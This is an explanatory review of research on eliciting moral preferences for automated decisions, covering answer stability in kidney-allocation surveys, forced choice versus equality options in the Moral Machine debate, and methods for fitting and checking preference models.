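People sometimes change their answers even when the wording and facts stay the same. To measure how often this happens, Boerstler and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. Each session had 60 scenarios, including six that appeared once per session in the first study and twice in the second. When repeating these six, the researchers varied only which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features.

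In each study, three of the repeated scenarios were meant to be easy and three were meant to be controversial. In one controversial scenario, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese.

Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability as the share of a person's answers to a case that matched the person's most common answer. The lowest possible value is therefore 50%.

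| Repeated cases | Split of all answers | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, three uncontroversial cases | At least 99 to 1 | 99.0–99.6% |
| Second study, first controversial case | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
| Second study, second controversial case (described above) | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Second study, third controversial case | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |
| First study, the one case that proved controversial | 41 to 59 | 89.7% |

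According to the abstract, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, but the range in the tables is 10–14%. For the uncontroversial cases in the second study, the figure was 1% or less. Individuals varied widely, from people who always gave the same answer to people who split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

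These figures understate how often the same person would give different answers in two separate surveys. Someone who chooses A 80% of the time has a stability of 80%, but two of their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Given the averages and the spread between people in the second study, two answers from the same person to the same controversial case would differ roughly one time in five. This agrees with earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on trolley-type dilemmas, in which 8–20% of participants changed their judgment when asked again.

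Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. In the second study, respondents had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial cases, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (11.4 to 13.7 seconds) than when they made it (9.1 to 10.0 seconds). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. People's answers were 99.0% stable on one easy case in which the patients differed in all five features.

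The difficulty of a case explains more of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues fitted an additive model to each person's answers and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were. In the controversial cases of the second study, people's answers were more stable when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. This fits the idea that people waver when the choice is difficult, but the method may exaggerate the link. The model was also fitted to answers from the repeated cases, so wavering on a case would itself pull the two patients' scores together.

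The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed about 74%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The session models used only about 60 answers each, while the models of different people used up to 600, so chance errors in fitting would reduce agreement between the session models more. Even an imaginary respondent who followed one fixed rule produced session models that agreed only 88–89% of the time. The difference of about 8 points between this respondent and the actual participants may reflect real changes in how people decided.

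The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody had a personal stake in the choices. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in the second study answered everything. The study may overestimate stability, because those who stayed may have been unusually careful and anyone who recognized a repeated case could repeat an earlier answer. Still, the contrast between the easy and controversial cases is large and supports Demaree-Cotton's expectation that firm judgments are harder to shift.

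### Instability that looks like disagreement

A survey that asks each question once can't distinguish people who disagree with one another from people who waver. In one invented group of 100 respondents, 70 always choose patient A and 30 always choose patient B. In a second group of 100, everyone is unsure and chooses A 70% of the time.

| | Firm disagreement | Shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of one survey | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 |
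| Lead of A in a model fitted to the pooled answers | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| People expected to change their answer in a second survey | 0 | 42 |

The model is the same for both groups, but giving the kidney to A overrides the settled view of 30 people in the first group and of nobody in the second. A separate model for each person would make sense in the first group, but in the second, models built from single answers would record differences between people that don't exist.

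Answers in real surveys vary both because people disagree and because individuals change their minds. In the three controversial cases of the second kidney study, the split of answers and the average stability imply that about two-fifths of the variation in single answers came from people changing their minds and the rest from lasting differences between people. A developer who treated all the variation as disagreement would greatly overstate how divided people were.

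The same baseline helps in interpreting framing effects. If 25% of people change their answer when the wording changes, but 20% change it when the wording stays the same, the new wording accounts for only about 5 points. Instability can't explain the gap between 72% and 22% in the disease problem, though, because random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out between large groups.

### Randomizing, rewording and repeating

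Randomizing the order of cases for each respondent takes little effort and stops any one case from always benefiting from its position. It averages over order effects without removing them, so the designer should record the order and check how much the answers depend on it. Each person's first answer is a useful comparison because earlier cases can't have influenced it. In pairwise comparisons, the designer should also randomize which patient appears on the left and which feature comes first.

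Parallel wordings need more planning. The designer can ask half the respondents who should get the kidney and the other half whom to turn down. If the answers agree once the second set is reversed, the designer can pool them with more confidence. If they differ, reporting only the average would hide the difference, as the 47% in the disease example does. Publishing both results is better, as is showing some respondents both versions so they can say which answer they stand by. If the versions keep producing opposite majorities, the data don't support a confident weight.

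Repeating a case is the only direct way to measure how stable people's answers are. Repeats are most useful in later sessions, when people are less likely to remember their earlier answers, and on close cases, because people rarely change their answers to easy ones. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that a single survey may be adequate when 80–90% stability is enough, but that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation shouldn't be based on just one. Close cases also provide the most precise information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, so a designer can't simply drop them to avoid instability.

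Repeating a question improves the data more for some respondents than for others. If someone chooses A 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, a single answer matches their usual choice 86% of the time, and the majority of three answers matches it 95% of the time. For someone who chooses A 55% of the time, using the majority of three answers raises the chance of a match only from 55% to about 57%. That person may have no settled preference, and a survey that accepts only A or B gives them no way to say so.

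## Offering answers: forced choice or equal treatment

A forced-choice question gives respondents no way to ask for equal treatment or remain undecided, and every Moral Machine dilemma was a question of this kind. In March 2020, *Nature* published a challenge to this design, along with a reply from the Moral Machine team. The critics and the team disagreed about whether the site's users really wanted cars to favour some people's lives over others'.

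### Three studies with a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the Moral Machine was bad at detecting a wish for equality. They recruited samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature. About half had to choose between two programs, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

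Of the respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those who were also offered equal treatment chose that instead. Bigman and Gray assigned the versions at random, so most people who chose women in the forced version would presumably have preferred equal treatment. The results cover 2,352 people and exclude another 647 who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether the survey had offered an equality option. The percentages therefore describe people who read the survey carefully.

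People might like "treat equally" only because it doesn't mention killing. In a second study of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore replaced it with an option in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most respondents still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% would still spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Perhaps respondents saw breaking the law as a choice, unlike being a man or being old.

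In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status, and 89.9% rejected it. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because the question grouped the three personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to consider age but not gender or status might also have rejected the second car, and the question didn't offer a car that considered age alone among the personal features.

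Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The pooled answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean the respondents wanted cars to discriminate by race.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept in their reply to Bigman and Gray that Moral Machine users could not say explicitly that a feature should be ignored. But each dilemma varied at least two features, so users who wanted cars to ignore age could choose on another basis, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, age would have made no difference on average.

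The gender results give this argument some support. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports that being female raised a character's chance of being spared in the Moral Machine by only 12 percentage points. In Bigman and Gray's forced version, where nothing else distinguished the two groups, respondents chose to spare women over men by 75 points (87.7% to 12.3%). The samples and questions differed, but many people may have relied on gender only when they had no other basis for choosing. The argument is weaker for social status, which made a difference of 35 points in the Moral Machine although most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore it.

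Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the equality option. It could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They note that for half of the eight questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower in the second study, which used the less flattering wording. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give the figures for age and number of lives:

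| Question | Answer when forced | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also used a different online panel and included no British respondents. Most people still wanted cars to ignore age. The original wording seems to have caused more trouble in the question about number of lives. If "treat equally" meant tossing a coin, the larger group would die half the time, yet only 0.3% of respondents wanted to save the smaller group. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that some people may have thought nobody would die if they chose equality.

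### Sliders that start from earlier answers

The reply also reports unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could put it in the middle to treat both equally. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

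The settings leaned clearly towards saving humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally, all of which had been strong preferences in the Moral Machine. Users most often set the sliders to equal treatment for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, where the Moral Machine had found weak preferences. The settings clearly differed from users' earlier choices only on social status. Those choices had favoured high-status characters, but the most common setting was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign of an implicit bias that users would probably not want a car to act on.

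However, the site started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair warn that people may not want to contradict their earlier decisions. The estimates could also be poor. Only two dilemmas focused on fitness, so someone who chose at random had a 50% chance of favouring the same side both times, and the slider could then start well away from the middle.

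Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This excludes people who never touched a slider, and there could be many of them, since only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved the least-used one. But moving a slider doesn't remove the influence of its starting point, since someone who wants equality may move it only part of the way. The analysis also leaves out anyone who was happy with a slider that started in the middle.

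If people did hesitate to contradict themselves, the gap for social status is especially convincing, because users moved away from their earlier choices anyway. The agreement on age is less so, because that hesitation could have produced some of it. A designer could measure the effect by starting the sliders at random positions and comparing where people leave them.

### Indifference, conflict and refusal

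Suppose three survey respondents choose whether a car should hit a man or a woman. One doesn't care, another is torn between strong reasons on both sides, and the third believes cars should never choose by gender. If all three pick at random, their answers won't show these differences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) offers a model that explains what such answers leave out.

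In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. The person adds up the support for each option separately, giving a score s₁ for one and s₂ for the other. The model then uses two numbers:

r = s₁ + s₂ (how much is at stake)

κ = s₁ − s₂ (how far one option leads)

A person is indifferent when r is very small, and in conflict when r is large but κ is comparatively small. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a trolley that must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that must hit either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers. With invented scores of 0.01 for each option in the first case, r is 0.02. With scores of 0.45 for each option in the second, r is 0.90. But κ is zero in both cases, so the usual logistic rule predicts a 50–50 split both times.

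Refusing to choose by gender raises a further problem, because equal treatment concerns how a car behaves across cases. Suppose a car will hit a woman unless it swerves into a man, and in a second case the two have changed places. Treating them equally means staying in the lane both times or swerving both times, so equal treatment alone doesn't tell the respondent which answer to give.

Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from single-case comparisons. If a priority supports each answer equally strongly when all possible rules for the other cases are considered together, adding it to the model changes only how noisy the answers look, so collecting more comparisons of the same type would not reveal it. The proof assumes that respondents treat all those rules alike. Someone who takes it for granted that cars stay in their lane will consistently choose that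 option, and a survey that includes both arrangements can then show that gender made no difference. It is safer to ask about both arrangements together, or to ask directly what rule the car should follow.

### Questions about policies and questions about cases

Bigman and Gray asked people how to program cars in general, while Moral Machine participants chose what one car should do in a particular crash. A person can consistently choose to save a child over an elderly stranger in a single emergency and still oppose a rule that puts every elderly person at greater risk for the rest of their life. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may either measure the same preferences differently or bring out different parts of preferences that people haven't yet made consistent.

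General questions can also lead people to answer on society's behalf. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) studied 529 people, mostly university students, in several countries. Respondents gave one to five stars to decisions in which a human driver or an autonomous car had hit one group to save another. Autonomous cars received about 0.1 stars more than human drivers for comparable decisions, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When respondents rated whether it is acceptable in general to let each type of driver make ethical decisions, they gave autonomous cars 0.66 stars less than experienced human drivers.

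Respondents who were asked for their personal opinion, regardless of what society thinks, were more accepting of autonomous cars, by about 0.4 stars, than those who weren't told whose opinion to give. Respondents who were asked what society thinks gave almost the same answers as those who weren't told. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that people largely answer general questions on society's behalf. The evidence is limited, with fewer than 90 people per version on average, and the study was about trust in machines rather than equal treatment. Still, some people who told Bigman and Gray that cars should ignore gender may have been reporting what they thought was socially acceptable.

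A developer who writes a car's rules is setting a policy, so it makes sense to ask people the policy question of whether age should count at all. But eight separate policy questions can't show how many extra deaths people would accept to protect someone crossing legally. To learn that, the developer needs cases that set features against each other, and these can leave out the features people rejected in the policy questions.

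### What an impartial car would do

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) distinguishes impartiality, which only rules out considering personal features, from the rule that determines what the car does. The car needs such a rule because it still has to hit someone even if it ignores gender. If a woman is in its path and a man is beside the road, a car that stays in its lane may be impartial, but it doesn't give her the same chance of survival as him.

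They tested this distinction with 102 people, who each judged nine cases involving a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. The third option was for the car to either stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating. They chose it in 90% of the gender cases, 74% of the status cases, and only 41% of the age cases.

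Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman interpret these choices as a preference for impartiality. Staying on course may also appeal to people who dislike making the car act, so the 76% may overstate how many cared about impartiality. That dislike does not explain the lower figures for random choice and alternation as easily.

This isn't an independent replication, because Bigman was involved, and the sample was small. But the results repeat the earlier finding for gender and status, and cast doubt on the one for age. The share choosing to ignore age has ranged from 41% to 77%, depending partly on the study and wording, so a developer shouldn't treat any of these figures as the public's settled view.

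The rule matters even more when the car can avoid some deaths. In another example from the 2025 paper, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves. Swerving one way would save the mother, and swerving the other way would save the child. Staying on course and choosing a direction at random are both impartial, but only the random choice saves one of them. A survey that offers only "treat equally" can't show which of these options a respondent means.

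### What undecided people do when they must choose

A pilot study in *Indecision Modeling* suggests that undecided people don't pick at random when forced to choose. If they did, forced choice would do little harm. In the study, 122 people each answered 15 questions about kidney patients. Sixty had to choose a patient, while 62 could instead flip a coin to decide who got the kidney. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

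| Treatment of coin-flip answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Respondents had no coin option | 83.4% |
| Coin answers discarded | 88.7% |
| Coin answers split equally between the patients | 77.3% |

Neither way of handling the coin answers reproduces the result of forced choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have chosen the coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. They leaned toward that patient, though many apparently didn't think their preference was strong enough to decide who got the kidney. The significance test treated every answer as independent even though each person gave 15, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

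*Indecision Modeling* also describes a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced answers would put heavier drinkers at a disadvantage that most respondents did not want to impose.

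People had various reasons for choosing the coin. In a larger study, the researchers fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used it at least once. The best-fitting explanation for 29 of them was that they flipped the coin when the patients seemed too similar, and for 22 it was that they flipped it when both patients seemed highly deserving. These classifications are uncertain because the researchers fitted each person's model to just 20 answers, but they are still a reason not to treat every coin flip as a tie.

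Later work has offered similar options to language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models chose a coin flip much less often than people did. Rewording the option to say that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, or that they are too similar made little difference. This makes language models poor substitutes for human respondents when a designer wants to find the cases people would rather not decide. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let language models answer "Equal" or "Depends", reported how often they did, and left those answers out when ranking their values. Reporting the rate matters because discarding undecided answers can make a preference look stronger, as the kidney pilot showed for people.

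### Choosing an answer format

No single format captures everything a designer might want to know:

| Format | What it measures well | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which way people lean when they must decide | Indifference, conflict and refusal |
| Equality option | Whether people want a feature ignored | Staying on course, choosing at random and hoping nobody dies |
| "Undecided" or coin flip | Which cases people would rather not decide | Close calls, hard conflicts and avoiding responsibility |
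| Separate ratings | Whether both outcomes seem acceptable or both seem wrong | Different views and different uses of the scale |
| Sliders | How much people say a feature should count | Equality and having no opinion, if the middle has no label |

Ratings can reveal an objection that forced choice hides. Suppose a respondent rates two programs, one that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. Two middling ratings suggest indifference, while two very low ratings suggest that the respondent objects to using gender at all. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman describe a 2021 study by De Freitas and Cikara that found this kind of objection. Participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular social group, even if it wasn't the group they favoured. But the labels on a rating scale can mix a mild opinion with a lack of information. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko defined two and four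 stars as leaning one way but suspecting that the pictures left out relevant facts.

There are still good reasons to force a choice. A car with failed brakes will take some course, whatever respondents say, and respondents may avoid difficult trade-offs if they're given an easy way out. Even weak preferences can help a developer who has to break ties. But in Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting respondents report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The way the simulated respondents reported indecision matched the learning program's assumptions, so the benefit may be smaller with real people.

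A designer can keep both kinds of information by asking in two steps. Respondents first choose an option or say that the feature should not count, that the options seem equally good, or that they can't decide. Those who don't choose an option then say what the car should do, with staying on course and choosing at random listed as separate answers. They can also say whom they would save if they had to pick, as long as the designer records this leaning separately from the first answers. The extra step takes time, so it may be best to use it for a random part of the sample and for features that people might reject.

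Sometimes the missing answer is a different course of action. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) collected human judgments of dilemmas in two versions, one with the original two options and one that also offered a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. Only 31 people took part across both versions, but the design is useful for decisions where a compromise is possible. In a kidney survey, for example, a designer could ask people what they would do instead before fixing the list of answers.

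## Fitting a model and finding what it misses

Survey answers may contain interactions that nobody thought to look for, and testing every possible one is impractical. The Moral Machine's characters and circumstances form more than 11,000 combinations of three features, and some patterns involve many more than three. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use a neural network, a flexible model that can learn interactions nobody has specified, to find where a simple model goes wrong. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published their work in April 2020, but the figures below come from the preprint.

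### Using a network to find the errors

The researchers began by fitting a simple choice model with 22 weights to the 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Twenty of the weights are for types of character, such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog. The other two adjust a group's score if the car has to swerve to save it or if its members are crossing illegally.

They then trained a neural network on the same decisions. Its input for each dilemma was 42 numbers that recorded how many of each character stood on each side, which side the car was heading for, and the state of the crossing signal. Unlike the simple model, the network can give a girl a different value depending on where she stands and who is with her.

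The researchers tested both models on dilemmas they had kept out of the training data. The network predicted worse than the simple model when trained on little data, but overtook it with enough data. People's choices therefore followed some pattern that the simple model had missed. The researchers then listed the dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most.

In the dilemmas at the top of the list, a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. For one of these, the simple model predicted that 69.9% of respondents would let the car hit the human. The network predicted 27.2%, and 30.1% of the 2,541 respondents did. The simple model added a penalty for swerving to a penalty for crossing illegally, and the two penalties outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal.

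The researchers added a feature that marks a choice between humans and animals. Further down the list, they found a similar problem with choices between old and young people. Both contrasts were among the six character dimensions that the Moral Machine team had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added all six and refitted the simple model. In the next round they added contrasts such as doctors against other people. In the last two rounds they combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's path, stopping when the simple model predicted about as well as the network.

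They also tried a more automatic method, which started with the two-way and three-way interactions and repeatedly dropped those that didn't clearly matter. After 14 rounds, it predicted slightly worse than the simple model did after one round of comparison with the network. A contrast between humans and animals depends on all 20 character types at once, so a search limited to three features at a time can't find it.

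Agrawal and colleagues call their final model entirely interpretable, but it has more than 200 weights, and some are misleading on their own. For example, the weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are nearly equal, but most of the preference for humans is in a separate weight of 1.034 for the contrast between humans and animals. To work out how much a dog counts in the model, a reader has to add up every weight that applies in a particular dilemma.

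The method also works outside the Moral Machine. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* applies it to choices between options with several attributes. The researchers asked a language model to suggest how people were deciding, turned the suggestion into a formal model, and improved that model by comparing it with Centaur, a large model trained on data from many psychology experiments. The resulting model predicted choices as well as Centaur did and was still interpretable. Proposing features can therefore be partly automated, though a person still has to judge whether each one makes sense.

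### Why not compare with the raw answers?

It would be simpler to list the dilemmas where the model's predictions are furthest from people's answers. The trouble is that such a list favours dilemmas with unusual answers. Let f be the true share of people who would choose an option, g the simple model's prediction, and y the share observed in the survey. If y differs from f by random noise with variance σ², then

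average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the error the researcher wants to find, and the second is noise. If n is the network's prediction, comparing the simple model with the network gives

average of (n − g)² = average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²]

The network is the better guide when the last two terms sum to less than σ² on average. Both depend on n − f, the network's error, which shrinks as the training data grow because the network learns about each dilemma from thousands of similar ones. Nobody knows f in practice, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed the network was good enough once it predicted better than the simple model.

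Noise alone can produce large gaps between a model's predictions and the survey data. Suppose a survey has 10,000 dilemmas with 100 answers each, the population is evenly split on all of them, and the model correctly predicts 50% every time. The largest gap will still be about 20 percentage points, so a researcher who starts with the largest gaps will be trying to explain chance variation.

The largest gap between the predictions and the Moral Machine data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the four humans. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so both predictions were almost certainly closer to the truth than the recorded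 figure.

Agrawal and colleagues describe this result as noise, but random variation among 649 people can't produce a gap that large. Perhaps the site recorded the answers wrongly, or someone submitted the same dilemma hundreds of times. The anomaly had little effect on the network's predictions because the network was trained on so many similar cases. A real exception could be smoothed over in the same way, so a dilemma whose result stands out from those of similar dilemmas is worth showing to new respondents before dismissing the result.

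### Small gains in accuracy, large errors in some cases

Accuracy here means the share of individual decisions that a model predicts correctly:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple choice model | 75.6% |
| With the six character dimensions | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts between characters | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
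| Looking up the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

No model can get close to 100%, because people disagree about the same dilemma. The last row gives a rough estimate of the highest possible score, but it is too high because it uses the same answers to make the predictions and to check them.

Four rounds of work raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, and a developer who looked only at this number might reasonably have kept the first model. However, a serious error can have little effect on average accuracy. In the human-against-animal dilemma described above, the first model's prediction was right for 30.1% of respondents, while the opposite prediction would have been right for 69.9%, a difference of about 40 points. Correcting errors of that size in just 3% of decisions would raise overall accuracy by 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points, as much as the whole improvement. This calculation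 is only an illustration, since the actual gain came from several kinds of dilemma.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect errors that leave the favoured option unchanged. If 75% of people would spare a pedestrian, a model that predicts 55% gets the same accuracy as one that predicts 75%. This may be why adding two-way combinations left accuracy at 76.4% but improved a measure of how well the model ranks decisions by probability.

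Developers should therefore report errors separately for each kind of case and give more attention to the kinds where a mistake would do the most harm, even if they are rare. One example is a car hitting a person to avoid a dog.

### Three predictions tested on new people

Agrawal and colleagues checked whether the patterns their search had found were accidents of the data. They published three predictions in advance and tested them on new dilemmas with about 2,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

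In the first experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the signal and the car's path, they saved the criminal 63–78% of the time and the other humans 79–91% of the time. When the signal and the car's path were the same, they saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other humans. The paper's text gives the difference as 11% to 28%, apparently as a proportion of the other humans' rate.

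The researchers interpret this as dehumanization, meaning that people don't extend to criminals the protection that humans normally have over animals. The experiment alone can't establish this, because an additive model with a low weight for criminals would predict the same result. Their better evidence comes from the Moral Machine data, where the model already gave criminals a low weight but still needed a separate correction for choices between criminals and animals. An experiment that also set criminals against other humans could test the interpretation directly.

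The second experiment was about children who cross illegally. Some dilemmas set a child against an old person, and others added an adult to each side. In an additive model, the two adults cancel out, and they nearly did in the Moral Machine data when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the child was crossing illegally, adding the adults lowered the share of respondents who saved the child's side by about 12 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who don't understand that they are breaking the law, but are less forgiving when an adult is crossing with them.

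The new experiment's results are harder to interpret. Adding the adults made a statistically significant difference in three of the four situations where the researchers predicted one, and in one of the eight where they predicted none. The average difference was about 6.5 points when the child was crossing illegally and 2 points otherwise, so the interaction was less than half as large as in the Moral Machine. The preprint's text and table also differ on the direction of the effect. According to the text, people saved the child's side less often when an adult was present, but the table shows them saving it more often. The table's column headings may be swapped, because the matching table of Moral Machine results is consistent with the text.

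The third experiment removed the crossing signal, so nobody knew who had the right of way. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people saved that person about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases. They saved men and large people less often than that average. A man in the car's path was saved 14% of the time without a signal, compared with an average of 25%. For a woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, a difference that could be chance. All eight predictions in this experiment held.

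Perhaps people interpret an unclear situation in favour of whomever they would rather save. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the logistic curve. If people saved a man 45% of the time when he crossed legally and 5% when he crossed illegally, the average would be 25%, but a point halfway between the two logistic scores would give only about 17%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the pattern in the percentages than for the explanation.

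### Prejudices and missing features

Adding the feature for criminals and animals made the model describe people's answers better, but that doesn't mean a car should use the feature. In three of the six situations the researchers compared in the Moral Machine data, most people saved the dog and let the criminal die. A program that copied the majority would do the same, with no information about what the person had done or whether a court had convicted them of anything.

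Finding such a pattern is still useful because a developer can then decide whether to remove it. This is a good reason to prefer a model with named features to a neural network that predicts equally well, since the same prejudice would be hard to locate among the network's roughly 3,000 parameters. Removing it would mean changing several weights, because the model gives criminals a low weight of their own and has several others that apply only when a criminal is involved.

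When the simple model predicts as well as the network, it has captured nearly all that the network can predict from those 42 numbers. This comparison doesn't test the effect of features the site never varied, such as the chance of survival. Both models were also trained on forced choices, so they can give the same answer even when it misrepresents what the respondent wanted.

### Models that follow people's own rules

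A model can also predict people's choices well without following the process people use to make them. Cousins and colleagues tried to build one that follows the kinds of rules people described in the kidney interviews, such as considering waiting time only above a threshold. Their model first applies an editing rule to each feature of a patient. The rule can drop the feature, turn it into a yes-or-no threshold, or make each extra unit count for less, and it can depend on another feature of the same patient. The model then adds up the results and compares the two patients.

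To test whether the method could recover a known rule, the researchers simulated five decision-makers. The first compared two patients, giving a patient one point for having more expected years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years, with some random noise in the final comparison. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds from the choices alone. An ordinary logistic model, which gives each feature a fixed weight per unit, spread the effects of dependents and waiting time evenly over their whole range.

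The researchers then fitted separate models to 55 people from the two-week kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. The table gives the average accuracy on comparisons they had held back:

| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Invented decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

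The two-stage model did clearly better than the logistic model on simulated decision-makers designed to use such rules. On real people, the two models did about equally well. Either these people mostly added up the features, or the comparisons they judged did little to distinguish the two kinds of rule.

The two models can describe the same person differently. For one participant, both gave the most weight to dependents and drinking. In the two-stage model, whether a patient had any dependents counted for much more than how many, and expected years of life counted only for patients without dependents. The logistic model missed both this threshold and this interaction. The two-stage model was 78% accurate and the logistic model 76%, but each figure varied by four or five points depending on which answers the researchers held back. Such a small difference is weak evidence for the more detailed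 account. Asking the participant would be a better test, and Cousins and colleagues agree that their models still need studies with users.

Some tie-breaking rules are beyond even this model. Suppose a respondent chooses the patient with more expected years if the gap is over five years, and otherwise the patient with more dependents:

| Patient | Expected years of life | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
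| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

The respondent chooses A over B and B over C because each gap is only four years. But C has eight more years than A, so the respondent chooses C over A. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce this circle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Cousins and colleagues fitted only single-score models, and they say an ideal decision process would avoid such circles.

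A developer may not want a program that chooses patient A over B, B over C, and C over A, but forcing answers that form such a cycle into scores hides the rule that produced them. To check for cycles, a survey can include all three comparisons within some sets of three patients. It should also repeat those comparisons, since people who waver on close cases will sometimes produce a cycle by accident.

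### Choosing each question from earlier answers

Fitting the wrong model does more damage when the survey uses that model to choose its questions. In active learning, a program updates its model of a respondent after each answer, then asks the question expected to improve the model most. One version picks the pair of patients for which the current model is least able to predict the respondent's choice. A Bayesian version tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of the respondent's preferences and picks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. When the model's assumptions are right, both versions need fewer questions than a survey that picks pairs at random.

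In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the assumptions are wrong. They simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features, then checked how well each method predicted 1,000 further choices. Because the respondents were simulated, the results show how the methods can fail but not how often they fail with real people.

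Some respondents changed their preferences partway through, for instance by switching to a single feature or adopting entirely new weights. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often performed the same as or worse than random questions for the rest of the survey. They were still choosing questions based partly on answers that no longer applied.

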